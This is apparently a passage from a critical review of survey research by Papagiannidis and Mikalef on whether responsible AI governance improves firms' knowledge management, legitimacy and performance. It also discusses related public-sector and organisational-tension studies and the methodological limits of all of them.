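The first survey ran for four weeks in April and May 2021 and collected answers from 144 firms in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark. Only 24 came from IT leaders the researchers invited by email. The other 120 came from senior IT executives found through a panel company, which recruits people to answer questionnaires.

The researchers proposed that responsible AI governance improves a firm's "knowledge management capabilities", meaning its ability to create, share and use knowledge internally, and that these improve its competitive performance. For example, if developers document where the data came from and how they changed it, the firm depends less on what any one employee remembers. Privacy rules can help too, because departments can share data more freely when they know who may see it. A firm that uses its knowledge well should find it easier to improve its products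 and processes.

They also expected governance to help more in firms with strong strategic alignment, where plans for technology fit the business strategy. The questionnaire had 58 questions, including five on knowledge management and three on alignment. Respondents rated performance by judging how far their firm outdid its main competitors in areas such as market share, delivery time and customer satisfaction.

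In the structural equation model, the coefficient from governance to knowledge management was 0.534, so a firm one standard deviation above average on governance would be expected to score about half a standard deviation above average on knowledge management. The coefficient from knowledge management to competitive performance was 0.747. Both coefficients were significant at the 0.1% level.

The results did not support the hypothesis about strategic alignment, whose coefficient of 0.069 was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Yet the paper's abstract presents alignment with the firm's strategy as the condition under which governance helps a firm gain and share knowledge. In the discussion, the researchers acknowledge that the hypothesis failed. They suggest, without having tested it, that managers should design policies from the top while technical teams build responsible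 AI from the bottom.

The model also has no direct link from governance to performance, so it cannot show whether governance helps firms other than through knowledge. The seven principles were also hard to tell apart in the answers. A standard check requires each concept to share more with its own questions than with any other concept. Transparency narrowly failed, scoring 0.69 on its own questions and 0.70 with fairness, although the researchers report that their measures passed. Respondents may have been giving a general opinion of their firm's AI instead of judging each principle separately.

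### The survey on legitimacy

For the second survey, Papagiannidis and Mikalef collected 329 responses in November and December 2023. According to the paper, 158 respondents worked in the United States, 44 in Spain, 39 each in France and Germany, 38 in Italy and 11 in the Netherlands. None of these countries is in Scandinavia, so the passage in the thesis that places the sample there is wrong.

The respondents included 74 chief officers, 56 IT directors and 49 business managers. About three quarters reported that their organization used chatbots, and 59% said it had used AI for only one or two years. Their experience therefore differs a good deal from that of the Norwegian energy firms, which built forecasting models.

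The paper appears to remain unpublished. The 2024 archive record of Papagiannidis's thesis lists it as an "unpublished manuscript", and NTNU's list of Mikalef's publications contained no published version as of June 2026. The Nordic survey was published in conference proceedings in 2022.

This time Papagiannidis and Mikalef proposed that responsible governance earns a firm legitimacy, the judgement that its conduct is proper, and that legitimacy brings loyal customers and motivated employees. Internal legitimacy is approval from people inside the firm, and external legitimacy is approval from customers, regulators and the public. The researchers also expected legitimacy to grow more when a firm told people about its governance.

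Of the 87 questions, 54 concerned governance, 10 legitimacy, 9 communication and 14 performance. Typical statements were:

- **Governance:** "We continuously assess the quality and integrity of our data"
- **External legitimacy:** "Our company has won social recognition and praise"
- **Internal legitimacy:** "Our activities can strengthen the internal cohesion in the company"
- **Performance:** "Our profitability has increased", compared with key competitors

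The model supported four of the five hypotheses. In the table, a t-value above about 2 means a coefficient is significant at the 5% level.

| Hypothesis | Coefficient | t-value | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance increases legitimacy | 0.591 | 9.016 | Yes |
| Communication increases legitimacy | 0.336 | 4.796 | Yes |
| Legitimacy increases firm performance | 0.306 | 3.477 | Yes |
| Governance increases firm performance directly | 0.549 | 6.646 | Yes |
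| Communication strengthens the link from governance to legitimacy | −0.029 | 1.593 | No |

The effect of governance on performance through legitimacy is the product of the two coefficients along that path:

0.591 × 0.306 = 0.181

A firm one standard deviation higher on governance would be expected to score 0.591 standard deviations higher on legitimacy, which is associated with a performance score 0.181 standard deviations higher. Adding the direct coefficient of 0.549 gives a total of 0.730, about a quarter of which runs through legitimacy. To estimate how much the indirect effect of 0.181 could vary by chance, Papagiannidis and Mikalef recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of their data. The middle 95% of the results lay between 0.073 and 0.288, so the effect is probably not zero, but its size is uncertain.

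Contrary to the hypothesis, communication was associated with higher legitimacy by about the same amount whether a firm's governance was strong or weak. Taken at face value, this means a poorly governed firm gains as much approval from talking about responsible AI as a well-governed one. Papagiannidis and Mikalef recommend that firms communicate their practices, but on this result, firms with few practices have just as much reason to talk about them.

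They also compared American with European respondents and found no significant difference. They suggest that responsible AI governance is too new for differences to have appeared, and that the two regions hold similar views on ethics. Splitting the sample in half also makes a modest difference harder to detect.

### Which principles the result depends on

To combine the seven principles into one governance score, the software gave each a weight, which reflects what that principle adds once the other six have been counted. The weights were very unequal:

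| Principle | Weight | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | 0.310 | Yes |
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.268 | Yes |
| Human agency and oversight | 0.250 | Yes |
| Environmental and societal well-being | 0.151 | Yes |
| Transparency | 0.083 | No |
| Fairness | 0.021 | No |
| Accountability | 0.000 | No |

Papagiannidis and Mikalef mention that some weights were not significant, but they do not discuss which principles had them. Firms that scored high on the other principles usually scored high on the three with low weights too, so those three added little separate information. The low weights therefore do not mean that fairness or accountability is useless, but the survey can't support the claim that either one in particular makes a firm more successful.

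The Nordic survey had broadly similar results. Of the seven principles, data governance had the strongest correlation with knowledge management (0.60) and competitive performance (0.68), and accountability had the weakest with both (0.33 and 0.47). The energy companies had also done far more about robustness than about fairness.

Both surveys measure governance by the seven principles, so neither tests the division into structural, procedural and relational practices. A manager could not learn from them whether to start by appointing someone, writing a procedure or training staff.

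### Why the coefficients do not show that governance works

Each respondent answered once, so the surveys cannot establish whether governance or profits came first. Governance may improve profits, but a profitable firm can also more easily afford an ethics board and a team to test its models. Competent management could produce both governance and profits. The arrows in a structural equation model represent the researchers' theory, and a good fit does not establish their direction. The researchers describe the Nordic survey as a snapshot, yet they write in its abstract that governance "will make a significant positive impact".

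The same person also rated both the firm's governance and its performance. Suppose two firms are identical, but one manager is an enthusiast who answers 6 to almost everything and the other is a sceptic who answers 4. Across many such pairs, governance would correlate strongly with performance even though the firms did not differ. In the second survey, Papagiannidis and Mikalef kept respondents anonymous, put the questions in random order and stopped people from returning to earlier sections. These precautions make it harder to give deliberately consistent answers, but an enthusiast will still give high ratings in every section. Papagiannidis and Mikalef also warn that respondents may have given socially acceptable answers or misremembered.

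Some of the questions also overlap. One statement measuring internal legitimacy says that the firm's activities "can increase employee satisfaction", while one measuring performance says that employee satisfaction has increased. Another measures internal legitimacy by operational efficiency, which most people would call performance. Part of the link between legitimacy and performance may therefore come from asking nearly the same thing twice. The measures of internal and external legitimacy were also not clearly distinct from each other, and some predictors in the main model overlapped by more than the study's own threshold, which makes the individual coefficients less dependable.

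A more basic problem is that a firm could keep its legitimacy and its profits while its systems continued to harm people. For example, a job applicant who never learns that a biased program ranked the applications has no reason to think worse of the company. The respondents who judged external legitimacy worked for the firms they were judging, so the survey contains no opinions from customers, regulators or the public. None of the 87 questions is about how many people a system treated wrongly, how many complained, or whether anyone got a decision reversed.

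Researchers can also follow firms over time instead of questioning them once. *Exploring the impact of responsible AI governance on corporate performance* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in firms affected by an event or policy with the change in firms that were not. This gives better evidence of causation if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The study still looks at benefits to the firm. A study of harm would need records such as complaints, appeals or error rates for different groups of people.

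### Public bodies and finance

Mikalef has also studied AI in public administration, where higher profits cannot be the reason for good governance. In *Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi (2024) set out to identify what public managers need to know and what their organizations need to do. They reviewed 48 documents, held an online workshop with 40 participants and conducted 19 interviews at seven public organizations, including Italy's National Institute for Social Security and the cities of Amsterdam and Trondheim.

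The researchers identified 34 governance practices, of which 14 were procedural, 12 structural and 8 relational. They also divided the practices by level, from strategy down to daily operations. The same scheme can thus organize practices in a ministry as well as in a power company, though here too the researchers did not test it against other schemes. The 34 practices come from the literature and the workshop as well as the interviews, so the seven organizations had not necessarily adopted them all.

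The report also lists 56 competences for the people who have to do the governing, of which 25 are technical, 16 are managerial, and 15 concern policy, law and ethics. Medaglia and colleagues argue that competences and governance reinforce each other, because people with the right knowledge develop better practices and good practices keep that knowledge up to date. This seems plausible. It resembles the Nordic survey's argument about knowledge management, but it treats knowledge as a condition for governance as well as a result of it. If both are true, the Nordic model is too simple, because it shows an effect in only one direction.

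They define governance as an organization's capacity to direct its technology strategy so that technology serves its goals. Like the older definition from Schneider and colleagues, this one does not require fairness. They address ethics mostly through the competences, which leaves much to the judgement of individual officials.

*AI transformation in the public sector* (Peretz-Andersson, Parida, Mikalef and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized Swedish municipality for 18 months, much longer than the energy studies followed their companies. The researchers took part in the municipality's daily work and the development of its AI strategy, interviewed people and analysed four cases of AI adoption. The obstacles were gaps in knowledge, limited resources and difficulty integrating AI, much as in the energy companies. The benefits included saved resources and new services for citizens. These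 findings concern adoption more than responsible practice, but the design is useful because researchers who are present for 18 months can see whether people follow a procedure after writing it. The drawback is that the researchers took part in the changes they were studying.

NTNU's list includes *The Role of Explainability In AI-Driven Financial Decision Making*, a 2026 article Mikalef wrote with Athina Ioannou and two others. Transparency is harder to provide for financial decisions than for the energy firms' forecasts. A person refused a loan needs an explanation specific enough to reveal a mistake and support an appeal, whereas a trader watching a dashboard may only need to notice that a number looks odd.

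### Are the tensions trade-offs?

The three energy companies had to weigh human oversight against performance, and privacy against speed. Such conflicts are common elsewhere. For *Organisational tensions in introducing socially sustainable AI*, Lanne, Nieminen and Leikas (2025) interviewed AI development experts from 42 public and private organizations in Finland and identified 12 pairs of tensions. They grouped these into tensions over values, the implementation of AI and its impacts.

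The Norwegian trade-offs were mostly about implementation, such as who may see the data or when an operator may overrule a model. The wider Finnish sample suggests that a firm can settle these questions and still face disagreement about what its AI is for and whom it affects. All the Norwegian firms were running AI systems, while some of the Finnish organizations were only planning to use AI, so they presumably expected some of the tensions they described but had not yet experienced them. Both studies relied largely on people who develop or manage AI, who may not notice the tensions that matter most to customers or to the employees whose work changes.

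Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, argue that organizations make these tensions worse by treating them as trade-offs. Such a firm looks for the best balance between the value and the risk of its AI. But technology, regulation and competition keep changing, and the firm reacts late, so its balance is always out of date. Jafari and colleagues describe value and responsibility as a paradox, in which the two conflict but also depend on each other. Careless use of AI eventually destroys value through fines and lost reputation, and excessive caution gives up the benefits.

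They propose four alternatives. A firm can accept the tension and work with it, emphasize value and responsibility in turn, apply different rules in different places, or look for a new solution that serves both. The third is probably the easiest to picture in the energy companies. For example, Company C could strictly limit access to household data and leave weather data open, instead of choosing one level of access for all its developers.

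The warning about delay is sensible, but the case against trade-offs is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that trade-off thinking makes tension grow without end. But they define the rate of growth as a product of absolute values and a positive factor for delay, none of which can be negative, so the equation rules out a decline in tension from the start. Their fourth strategy also asks a firm to maximize value while keeping risk below a limit, which is itself a trade-off. Twelve experts rated the framework favourably, but Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that it is mainly conceptual and still needs large-scale testing.

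A firm can avoid most of the problem by reviewing its decisions regularly. If Company A checked every few months how operators' changes affected its results, it could adjust their powers as the model and the market changed. It would still be making a trade-off, but it would be using current information to make it.
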